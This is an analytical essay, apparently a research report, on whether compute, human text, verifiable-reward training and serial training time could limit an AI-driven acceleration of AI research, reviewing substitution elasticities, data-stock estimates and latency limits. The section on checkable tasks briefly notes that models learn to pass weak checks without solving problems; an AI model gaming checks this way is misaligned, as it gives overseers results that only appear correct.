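| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9× | 5.6× | 5.7× |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8× | 4.0× | 4× |
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |

The dispute over compute bottlenecks is largely about which row of the table describes AI research. The 20 million automated researchers that OpenAI's chips might support would outnumber its human staff thousands to one, so the third column is the better guide to the early years. The choice of row matters less in that column, because moving from ρ = −0.5 to ρ = −0.1 raises the pace about fivefold but the ceiling 256-fold.

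The ceiling also depends on α, which Davidson sets at 0.5 in his examples. If laboratories buy the cheapest mix of inputs, α equals labour's share of research spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training frontier models. With α at one third, the ceilings at ρ = −0.1, −0.2 and −0.5 fall to 58, 8 and 2.3. Companies should be able to calculate the true share from their accounts, but they rarely publish it. Epoch AI put Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models, but could not separate out staff costs.

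K would not stay at 1 either, because automated researchers also run on chips. The ceiling is proportional to K, so if a laboratory moved half its research chips from experiments to running AI researchers, the ceiling would halve. At ρ = −0.5, a thousandfold increase in labour would then make progress 1.9 times as fast, instead of 3.8 times.

### Borrowing a number from manufacturing

Epoch AI made the economists' version of the sceptical case in an essay that Forethought quotes at length. It argued that labour and capital are hard to substitute for each other in much of the economy, and probably in AI research too. It cited Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 for σ in US manufacturing, and concluded that at this value a software-driven explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. A σ of 0.7 means a ρ of about −0.43 and, with equal weights, a ceiling of about five. Epoch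 AI acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research itself.

Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings from about 2 to 100, but he gives several reasons for not applying them to AI. The studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would raise it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to show easier substitution, and an economy's long-run growth fits ρ = 0 well. Charles Jones has suggested that firms gradually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Manufacturers may need decades to do this, but very fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

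The economic studies also count workers but don't account for improvements in their ability. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone in a laboratory were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. The median guess was six times. The survey was tiny and the question hypothetical, but if the guess is even roughly right, ability matters a lot at today's level of compute.

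These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but we can't derive a better one from them. Davidson's own range for ρ, from −0.2 to 0, comes mostly from his judgement about how much unlimited researchers could speed up progress. Based on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, he finds a maximum speed-up below 10× implausible and one below 30× somewhat implausible, then works back to the ρ that fits. Someone who expected a maximum of only 5× could use the same method to arrive at −0.43, and Davidson accepts that sceptics could do this.

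### Two answers from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research. They assembled 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They then inferred σ from what the companies bought as prices changed:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

H is the number of human staff, w is their wage and p is the price of compute. If compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace people with compute will buy much more compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions will keep the same mix. The slope of the relationship is therefore σ.

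Using raw research compute, Whitfill and Wu estimated that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute had become much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies they studied had increased compute per employee by an even larger proportion. If this estimate is right, labour can easily substitute for compute, and a fixed supply of compute does not put a ceiling on research output.

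Their second version of the model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its frontier model. This number is proportional to research compute divided by the compute of the frontier training runs. The estimate of σ is then −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

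The two results differ because the price of an experiment depends on how big it has to be. If the price of a FLOP falls tenfold while the frontier run grows 100-fold, an experiment of fixed size costs a tenth as much as before, but one that must use a thousandth of the frontier run's compute costs ten times as much. In the companies' data, the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, yet compute took a growing share of spending. Buyers who spend a larger share on something as it gets cheaper are using it to replace other things, but if they do so as it gets more expensive, they probably cannot manage without it.

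So the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the frontier run. Whitfill and Wu include a multiplier for how informative small experiments are, equal to 1,000 if researchers can learn what they need from a run with a thousandth of the frontier compute. A constant multiplier changes neither their estimate of σ nor the conditions for an explosion, so informative small experiments are not enough to escape the bottleneck. Researchers would have to keep reducing the fraction of frontier compute that a useful experiment needs.

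Whether an explosion occurs depends heavily on σ. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r is above 1. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates indefinitely only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that even a human team of constant size would make accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but r is multiplied by labour's weight. With a weight of one half, r, measured over all research inputs together, has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate.

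Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their data are weak. They had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu later estimated that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute that year as on its final training runs. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect the results if the true ratio is constant, because the constant term absorbs the error. But a ratio that changed over the decade could distort both results, especially the second, because the assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so the equation's close fit to the data (an R² of 0.98) is poor evidence that it is right.

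Other inputs are rough too. The headcounts mix researchers with other staff, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the mix of chips each company used is partly guesswork. The first estimate also depends on which years are included and how compute prices are calculated. Using only data from 2020 onwards gives 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is too imprecise to rule out a value below 1. Calculating compute prices differently gives 0.89, which is below 1 but, with equal weights, still allows a ceiling of more than 300. The second estimate stays close to or below zero under all these changes.

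One check counts against the first version. If raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not change σ, but it lowered σ from 2.58 to −0.10. The check is less convincing because research compute was itself calculated from training compute.

Neither σ = 2.58 nor σ = 0 can be right at the extremes. At σ = 2.58 with equal weights, a laboratory with almost no compute would still make progress at about a third of its old pace, and it could recover the rest by roughly tripling its staff. At σ = 0, a billion brilliant researchers could not improve on today's team, even by spotting a bug before it ruined an experiment. Forethought describes a thought experiment, which Davidson credits to Ryan Greenblatt, where an unlimited number of AI minds do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and need no other chips. Labour could therefore replace compute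 entirely in principle, but it would take an absurd amount of labour. The formula may describe small changes to the present mix of labour and compute well enough, but the argument is about enormous changes.

### Must experiments grow with the frontier?

Davidson's main reply is that researchers need experiments rather than compute as such. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The number of experiments they can run would then grow along with the automated workforce.

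Chan and colleagues note that better algorithms do not remove the bottleneck in the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, because they make the frontier training run more efficient by the same proportion as the experiments. A laboratory that used the gain to train a more capable model would also have to test its next ideas on more capable models, so the number of useful experiments would stay the same.

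Davidson replies that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If progress depended on such experiments, it should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This is a strong argument against a σ close to zero but a weaker one against 0.7, because leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year in the 2020s and could have made up for some of the drop in experiments. Some of the measured progress also came from running older ideas at larger scale.

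Researchers already forecast the results of large runs by training a series of small models, fitting a curve to the results and extending it. Chan and colleagues point out that such forecasts can start from very small runs, and automated researchers might improve the method. But it works best for a known design, and it can mislead even there. Developers trained on too little text because of advice that came from fitting curves to smaller runs, until the Chinchilla study corrected it. The method is even less useful for judging a new architecture whose advantage appears only at scale.

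Better judgement could also reduce the number of experiments a laboratory needs. If one experiment in ten leads to an improvement and better choices raise that to one in five, the same chips produce twice as many improvements. The gain has a limit, which in this example is tenfold, when every experiment succeeds. There is some evidence that AI judgement is improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, and that Claude Mythos Preview's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Nobody has published how many experiments such an advantage saves.

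Abundant automated engineers could also make better use of existing chips by stopping failing experiments early and keeping chips busy between runs. Forethought also argues that laboratories would turn to whichever kind of research needed the fewest chips, such as building better tools around existing models. In the production function, a shortage of experiments holds back all progress, but an explosion might need only one route that avoids the shortage. The easy routes may run out, however, leaving only a temporary spurt of growth. A laboratory with nearly perfect code would still need experiments to find out whether a new architecture works.

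Davidson concludes that compute probably would not prevent the early stages of an explosion but could well stop it after a few orders of magnitude. He argues that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. This overstates the similarity, since the pace after a thousandfold increase in labour ranges from 10 to 32 times today's, though even 10 times would be a drastic acceleration.

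He puts the chance of gaining five orders of magnitude of effective compute within a year, without new hardware, at 10% to 40%. In a later review of algorithmic progress, Epoch AI put the chance of something similar at about 15%. The two camps are closer on the odds of an extreme outcome than you might expect from their arguments about ρ.

### Measuring the feedback directly

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tries to get round the production function. Instead of estimating ρ, Cunningham and colleagues ask how much research effort increases when AI models get a little better. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method Ho and colleagues developed for putting models on a single scale. Progress accelerates without more chips or people if

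(return to research) × (extra research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

The paper sets the first term at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown roughly threefold a year. The third term is about 6.5, the number of points a model gains when its training compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, which means each index point has to add more than about 15% to research effort.

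The paper estimates that each point gained in the recent past raised engineers' productivity by 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when the effect of AI on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain, which is 9% a point over 16 points, because 1.09^16 is about 4. The real figure is probably lower, since the fourfold gain is self-reported and covers individual tasks rather than research as a whole. But the return per point has been rising, so an average over more than a year understates its current level.

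The comparison also depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. It assumes threefold growth a year, the 2024 estimate for pre-training. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated for the most capable models, the threshold would fall to 9.4%, almost exactly the paper's estimate for the recent past. At tenfold it would be 7.3%, and the feedback would already be strong enough. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold, and the hundredfold rise in OpenAI's coding inference suggests that inputs are growing faster than they were.

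The need for experiments also affects the middle term, the extra effort per index point. In one version of the model, this term equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3. That number, based on research from 2023, compares the value of better AI researchers with the value of more of them. Even at 0.3, running AI researchers would have to take just over half of all research spending to reach the 15% threshold, leaving less than half for human staff and experiments combined.

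Spending could also reveal σ. As AI labour gets cheaper, laboratories will spend a growing share of their budgets on it if σ is above 1, and a shrinking share if σ is below 1, as money moves to the scarcer input, experiments. OpenAI's recent figures show a steep rise, but it started from close to zero at about the time the models became good enough to use, so it would have happened whether σ was above or below 1. Spending data from the next few years will be more informative.

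In a note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham describe the paper's calibration as a very loose first draft. They find no overwhelming evidence for any single bottleneck, including experiments, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What laboratories could measure

The most direct test would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare what they achieve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes this, acknowledges that it would be expensive, and suggests using AI labour instead of people to reduce the cost. Its cheapest alternative is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

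Doubling the labour is too small a change to settle the dispute. With equal weights, it raises the pace by 41% if ρ is −0.1 and by 37% if ρ is −0.5. No survey of managers could detect that difference, and a trial would need a great many teams to do so. With a hundred times the labour, the pace rises 7.7-fold if ρ is −0.1 and 3.3-fold if ρ is −0.5. A laboratory cannot hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it can give some teams a hundred times the budget for AI agents while holding their experimental compute fixed. Such trials have become feasible only recently. If they ran for long enough, they would also capture the effect of reorganising research around cheap labour.

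A laboratory's past experiments could show whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models. For each improvement that went into a frontier model, the laboratory's records should show the smallest run in which the benefit was clear. If that run has stayed a constant fraction of the frontier run's size, the pessimistic version of Whitfill and Wu's model is closer to the truth. If the fraction has been shrinking, compute is less of a constraint than that version implies. The records would also have to include failed ideas, since methods that looked good in small runs and then disappointed are evidence that small runs can mislead.

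Spending data would be easier to publish. Chan and colleagues propose a breakdown of this spending. Several years of that breakdown, together with prices, would replace the weakest assumption in Whitfill and Wu's estimates and provide a value for α, as long as compute for experiments was listed separately from compute used to run AI researchers.

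## Training data: human text, generated data and real-world tests

A laboratory with enough chips for all its experiments would still need training data. Language models have learned mostly from text that people wrote for other purposes, and cheaper chips don't make people write faster. Faster design work could ease a data shortage only by getting more out of existing text or by finding other sources of data.

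### How much data a training run needs

Engineers estimate the compute of a training run with a simple formula:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, training takes about two FLOP per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change, so C ≈ 6ND. A developer can use the same compute to train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. The Chinchilla study found that about 20 tokens per parameter gave the best results. At that ratio, N = D/20 and C ≈ 0.3D², so the data needed grows with the square root of compute.

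A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP then needs about 41 trillion tokens. In a 2024 study of the limits to scaling, Epoch AI judged a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP feasible by 2030. That run would need about 820 trillion tokens, which is only 20 times the data for 400 times the compute, because the model also becomes 20 times as large.

Model and data have to grow together because each reduces a different part of the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

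L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks only as the data grow. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) estimated β at 0.435, so each doubling of the data cuts the third term by 26%.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is only an illustration, because many developers now use far more data. A smaller model costs less each time a customer uses it, so developers can save money overall by training one on more text than the rule recommends, which engineers call overtraining. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts current practice for overtrained models at around 2,000 tokens per parameter.

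Mixture-of-experts (sparse) models also need more data, according to the LessWrong essay *Slowdown After 2028*. They get better results from the same compute than dense models, which use every parameter for every token. But the best number of tokens per active parameter is about three times as high as for a dense model when one parameter in eight is active, and six times as high when one in 32 is. Meta found that about 40 tokens per parameter was best for its dense Llama 3 model, so the essay estimates 240 for a model with one parameter in 32 active. That is 12 times the Chinchilla ratio, and it raises the data needed for a given compute budget by a factor of √12, or about 3.5.

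| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed at 20 per parameter | Tokens needed at 240 per active parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 | 41 trillion | 140 trillion |
| 4 × 10^27 | 115 trillion | 400 trillion |
| 5 × 10^28 | 410 trillion | 1,400 trillion |
| 2 × 10^29 | 820 trillion | 2,800 trillion |

The last column is less certain than the other figures because the ratio of 240 comes from combining the results of separate studies and extrapolating them to much larger runs.

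### The stock of human text

The standard estimate of the supply comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), which puts the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure excludes text too poor to train on and allows for the benefit of training on the rest more than once. The paper projected that language models would use all of this text between 2026 and 2032. Models trained at the Chinchilla ratio would use it all in 2028, with a training run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Fivefold overtraining would move the date to 2027, and hundredfold overtraining to 2025.

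The same group had already revised its forecast once, having expected in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Later work showed that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and scientific papers, which made the estimated stock five times as large. The finding that models can train on the same text several times raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

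In its wider 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and would hold 50% more by 2030. It estimated that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030 if images, video and audio were included, enough for training runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Compute rises roughly with the square of the data, so the 50-fold range in the data estimate produces a range of more than 3,000-fold in the size of the largest possible run.

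More recent statements use much the same numbers. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI again uses a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens and says frontier runs could exhaust public text before 2030. Chan and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028. Their source is the 2024 paper by Villalobos and colleagues, so their claim isn't an independent measurement.

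The date is plausible, though. Two models released in 2025, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, were trained on 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens. Epoch AI found that training datasets had been growing 2.7 times a year, and at that rate a dataset of 40 trillion tokens reaches 300 trillion in about two years. If training compute grows fourfold a year, keeping the ratio of tokens to parameters constant requires doubling the data each year, but Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows by only 3% a year.

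Running out of human text would slow progress rather than stop it. Developers could keep training larger models on the same text, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate could provide the equivalent of up to two orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling before the gains level off. Private messages would add more text, but they are scattered across competing companies and using them raises legal problems, which faster design work does not solve.

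### Learning more from the same text

The simplest response to a shortage is to train on the same text again. A 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues found that training for up to about four passes, or epochs, was nearly as good as training on the same amount of new text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that in the same study, useful gains continued to about 16 passes and ended at 40. With four passes, 40 trillion tokens could replace about 160 trillion tokens of new text with little loss.

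The rule may not hold for the largest models. Qin and colleagues trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on between 30 million and 30 billion tokens of fresh text. They then added up to 120 billion further tokens, either by repeating the text or by having a small language model paraphrase it. For each run they calculated how much an added token was worth compared with a fresh one, which they call η:

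L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

D′ is the number of added tokens. An added token is worth as much as a fresh one if η is 1 and nothing if η is 0. They found that the total benefit, ηD′, levels off as a developer adds tokens, and does so sooner for larger models and for models that already have plenty of text per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, their fitted formula implies that unlimited repetition helps a model with 600 million parameters at most as much as adding fresh text four times the size of the original dataset. The limit falls to about two times at 3 billion parameters and 0.6 times at 70 billion.

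The last two numbers are extrapolations well beyond the models that Qin and colleagues trained. They also mention a contrary theoretical result, that larger models can make more use of repeated data in linear regression, a much simpler setting. A reader of *Slowdown After 2028* had already suspected that very large datasets benefit less from repetition because they are, in effect, already repetitive. Ten thousand descriptions of different churches may teach a model about as much as one description read ten thousand times. Another reader replied that rare facts might appear only once in a hundred billion tokens, so adding even unoriginal text gives the model more examples of them.

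Better training methods can also extract more from each token when compute is plentiful. Kim and colleagues allowed their models only 200 million tokens of web text but as much compute as they could use. With standard settings, too many passes over the text or too large a model caused overfitting, meaning that the model fitted the training text closely but predicted new text less well. They largely solved this with stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. Their largest models did best with about 30 times the usual weight decay, and results then kept improving as models grew. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, likewise found that strong weight decay reduced the harm from overfitting by about 70%, though past some point a larger model was still a better use of compute than another pass.

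Kim and colleagues got an even larger gain from ensembles, in which they trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the standard recipe would have done with 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to unlimited compute, they estimated 5.17 times. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but they kept 83% of the benefit in a single model trained on text generated by an ensemble of eight.

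In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model of 3 billion parameters on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models, trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They call this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but the 73-billion-token run used its original settings. Smaller batches and repeated passes raised a single model's score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%, so the gain would probably be smaller against a well-tuned model trained on the full data.

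Automated researchers should be good at finding more methods of this kind, because tests on small datasets cost little to run. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes a benchmark called slowrun, which fixes the training text at 100 million tokens and sets almost no limit on compute. But nobody has shown that the gains persist at frontier scale. Kim and colleagues extrapolated from tests on up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the Llama 4 Scout dataset is 25,000 times as large as the largest of those.

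The methods also use more compute to make up for limited text. If each of the five models in the best ensemble made 16 passes over the data, as the recipe suggests, the ensemble used roughly 10,000 times as much compute as the Chinchilla rule would assign to 200 million tokens. No frontier developer has enough spare compute to scale up its own training by that factor. Techniques like these become more useful as compute grows relative to the supply of text, so they would help least if fast design suddenly made chips the scarce input.

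### Images, video and generated text

How much training data images, video and audio would add depends on how they are converted into tokens. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that they might triple the available data, and its later forecast suggests that they might increase it tenfold or more. Since compute can grow with the square of the data, training runs could then use 9 or 100 times as much compute. But video tokens help only if they teach the model something useful, and at the time of the later forecast, models still did worse on simple questions about images than on harder questions about text. Researchers might find a better way to train models on video, and they could then use recordings that already exist.

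Developers can also use models to generate training text. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 37 trillion a year. Chan and colleagues estimate that the company's present chips could generate 10^13 tokens a day. If used for nothing else, those chips could match the whole 300-trillion-token stock of human text in a month. The difficulty is generating text that teaches a model something new. A model that only imitates its training text adds no new facts, and several studies have found that models get worse when they train on their own output.

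Generated text can still help. In one of Kim and colleagues' experiments, a model trained from scratch on a mixture of real text and text from an identical, already trained model outperformed that earlier model. They suggest that this works like a hidden ensemble, and that keeping real text in the mixture prevents the decline. Paraphrasing can also speed up training, but Qin and colleagues expect it to be ineffective for models of 7 billion parameters or more. This may be partly because their paraphrases came from a model with only 1.7 billion parameters. A stronger model that checked facts, worked out consequences and filled gaps might help more, and automated researchers could design such a system quickly.

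### Tasks with answers a program can check

Generated data is most useful when something outside the model can check whether the output is good. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the model more likely to reason in the ways that led to correct answers. People have to supply only the problems and a way to check the answers. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek's R1 model started from an estimated tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers and generated trillions of tokens of attempts, on the order of 100,000 for each human-written token.

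*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the main areas where such checks exist. Unit tests can check code, proof assistants such as Lean can verify each step of a formal proof, databases can confirm some facts, and games have winners. Machines can also write many of these tasks. A program could delete a function from working software, ask a model to restore it, and check the result with the software's own tests. Instant design would make such tasks abundant, but every attempt would still use chips.

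The checks have to be good because training rewards whatever passes them. A model can learn to pass a weak check without solving the problem, and more training makes this worse. Automated engineers could write stricter checks, but they would first have to notice the loophole.

It is also unclear how much new ability this kind of training creates. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Slowdown After 2028* cites a 2025 study in which trained models did better than their base models when k was small, but the base models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. On that evidence, the training mostly made models more reliable at solving problems they could already solve occasionally. How far it could improve a model would then depend on what the model had already learned from text, so the shortage of text would again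 limit progress.

Later results make a low ceiling less likely. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that trained models beat their base model on competition mathematics at every k up to 32, which is still well short of 400. Chan and colleagues report that in 2023 AI systems completed AI research tasks that take people seconds, and that they have since progressed to tasks that take experts hours or days. The base models also improved over those years, so this progress doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, but it is hard to explain if training was already close to its limit in 2025.

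### How far the skill carries over

If practice on code and mathematics made a model better at everything, only the supply of checkable tasks would matter. Yin and colleagues tested this by training the same 4-billion-parameter model in every run, on 5,000 prompts and with the same algorithm, changing only the type of prompt and the source of the reward. In some runs, a program or a small model compared the final answer with a known one. In others, a reward model trained on human preferences graded the whole response.

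| Training | Competition maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 43.4% | 4.3% |
| Maths with checked answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 43.4% | 29.9% |
| Questions from many subjects with checked answers | 77.6% | 84.2% | 38.9% | 35.1% |
| Conversation graded by a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 49.0% | 61.2% |

Maths training raised the coding score by 24 points, even though the maths problems contained almost no programming. It did not improve the score on the hard science questions, and training on checked questions from many subjects lowered that score. Conversation improved, but only to about half the level the reward model achieved.

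Training on more checked questions did not close the gap. A separate model trained on 46 times as many scored 30.3% on conversation, about the same as the model trained on 5,000 maths problems. Yin and colleagues also found that most of the gain on checkable tasks came from the first 1,000 prompts, while conversation kept improving as they added more. The reward model had learned from a large collection of human judgements, so its advantage still depended on people, but developers can reuse those judgements to grade any number of new responses.

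*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports transfer between more closely related tasks, from finding counterexamples to theorems to solving ordinary mathematics problems. Each theorem had its own program to check the counterexamples. The base model scored 13% on MATH-500, a test of ordinary problems. Training it to imitate examples raised this to 55%, mostly because it began to present its answers in the required format. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 65%, and this second gain is better evidence of improved reasoning.

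Skill therefore seems to carry over well between neighbouring subjects with clear answers, and less well to work that takes judgement. The evidence comes from small models and short answers. Yin and colleagues used another AI model to grade the conversations in their experiment, and they didn't test physical work or long projects in which a model uses tools and recovers from its mistakes. Frontier models might transfer more skill because they have more knowledge to draw on, but nobody has published an equally controlled experiment on them.

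### When the answer has to come from the world

In biology, robotics and most other practical fields, the check itself takes time and money. Yin and colleagues' training runs show how much difference this makes. Each consisted of 60 rounds with 1,024 attempts in each, or about 61,000 attempts, and took around three hours on eight GPUs. Suppose that every attempt had instead been a proposed molecule, and that checking it took a laboratory test costing $100 and lasting a week:

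- The tests would cost about $6 million.
- Even with all 1,024 tests in a round running side by side, the training would last 60 weeks, because each round starts from what the model learned in the last.

Real-world tests can also give wrong results. A program that adds two numbers correctly today will do so tomorrow, but a cell culture may respond differently to a molecule being tested for reasons unrelated to the molecule. Training a model then takes several tests of each attempt to provide as much information as one reliable test would.

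Simulation can replace some real-world tests. A simulated robot can practise faster than a real one, and a model trained on past experiments can predict the results of new ones. But the quality of the measurements limits the quality of the predictions. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, depended on existing databases of structures that scientists had determined by experiment. Epoch AI expects such specialist data to matter most where other data cannot substitute for it and where collecting it takes special skill or equipment. With instant design, choosing the most informative experiments and planning automated laboratories would take no time, but someone would still have to build the laboratories and run the tests to get the measurements.

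Clinical trials are even slower. Epoch AI notes that under the present approval process, the drugs that will reach patients by 2030 were already in development in 2025. It expects digital research to advance proportionally more than physical research over this period. A data shortage is therefore likely to hold models back much more in medicine and manufacturing than in software and mathematics.

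AI research is mostly on the favourable side of that divide, so the software feedback loop could continue even if models learned little more about biology. The hardest decisions in AI research provide less feedback. A laboratory may need months of work and a large training run to find out whether it chose the right research programme, and it then has only one result to learn from, whereas a coding problem yields thousands. People can grade the intermediate steps for now, but Chan and colleagues point out that people may struggle to provide useful examples for systems more capable than themselves.

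## Time that cannot be run in parallel

A large training run takes months partly because each step starts from the result of the one before. More chips can shorten a step, but they cannot start it before the previous step finishes. The same is true of successive generations of models, and of research in which each experiment depends on the last.

### Steps inside a training run

In each step of training, the model makes predictions for a batch of text, which engineers call the forward pass. The backward pass then works out how each parameter should change, and the training program adjusts them all. The next step needs the adjusted parameters, so the run has a minimum length:

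minimum duration = (training tokens ÷ tokens per batch) × time for one forward and backward pass

A hypothetical training run on 800 trillion tokens, in batches of 60 million, would take 13.3 million steps, or 154 days at one second per step. The Chinchilla rule gives about this much data for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the size Epoch AI judged feasible by 2030. Finishing each step in a second would require about 36 million chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and running at 40% utilisation.

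The developer could shorten the run by using larger batches, which reduce the number of steps, or by spreading each step over more chips, but both methods eventually stop working.

### How large a batch can usefully be

A larger batch gives a more reliable estimate of how the parameters should change. While batches are small, doubling their size halves the number of steps and the model needs no extra text. As batches grow, the estimate is already good and more text improves it less. The critical batch size marks this change. *Power Lines* (2025) defines it with a formula equivalent to:

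D = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

D is the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss with batches of B tokens, D_min is the fewest tokens that could reach that loss, and B_crit is the critical batch size. At B = B_crit, the run needs twice the minimum number of tokens and steps. With batches nine times as large, it needs ten times the minimum tokens and 1.1 times the minimum steps. That is five times as much computation as at B_crit for 44% fewer steps, and no batch size could save more than half.

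The critical batch size rises with the amount of training data. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* cites a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues that found it proportional to D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens. For 800 trillion tokens, the fit gives 180 million tokens per batch, or 230 million with the slightly different constant in *Power Lines*. The 60 million in the example may therefore be conservative, although the fit comes from a model with only 302 million parameters. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also reports that the critical batch size grows mainly with the amount of data rather than the size of the model.

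The critical batch size still grows more slowly than the dataset. With ten times the data, it is about three times as large, so the training run needs 3.4 times as many steps.

### Delays between chips

Engineers can split a training step across chips by giving each chip a different part of the batch, different layers of the model, a different part of the same layer or, in a mixture-of-experts model, different experts. They usually combine several of these methods. Falcon-180B's developers, for instance, split the batch 64 ways, the layers eight ways and each layer another eight ways, so training ran on 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs.

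The chips have to exchange results, and this takes up more of the time as each chip's share of the work shrinks. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ FLOP but moves only about 3d² numbers to and from memory. Halving d cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight but the data movement by only a factor of four, so past some point the chips spend most of their time waiting for data.

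Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated that in a three-month run on the hardware of the time, utilisation would begin to fall at about 10^28 FLOP, or about 10^30 with specialised high-bandwidth connections between servers. Three-month runs above roughly 10^31 FLOP would be impossible at any cost.

The upper limit is the latency wall. Latency is the delay before a message between chips arrives, which remains however much data the connection can carry. Epoch AI counts four exchanges per layer in each step, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so:

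shortest possible step = 4 × number of layers × latency

With 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds, a training step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so about 1.8 billion steps fit into three months. With batches of 4 million tokens, the size used for GPT-3, that is enough to train a model of almost 400 trillion parameters at the Chinchilla ratio, which takes around 2 × 10^31 FLOP. In its 2024 study of the limits to scaling, Epoch AI allowed for runs of two to nine months and put the latency limit between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP, or 15 to 500 times the run it expected to be feasible by 2030.

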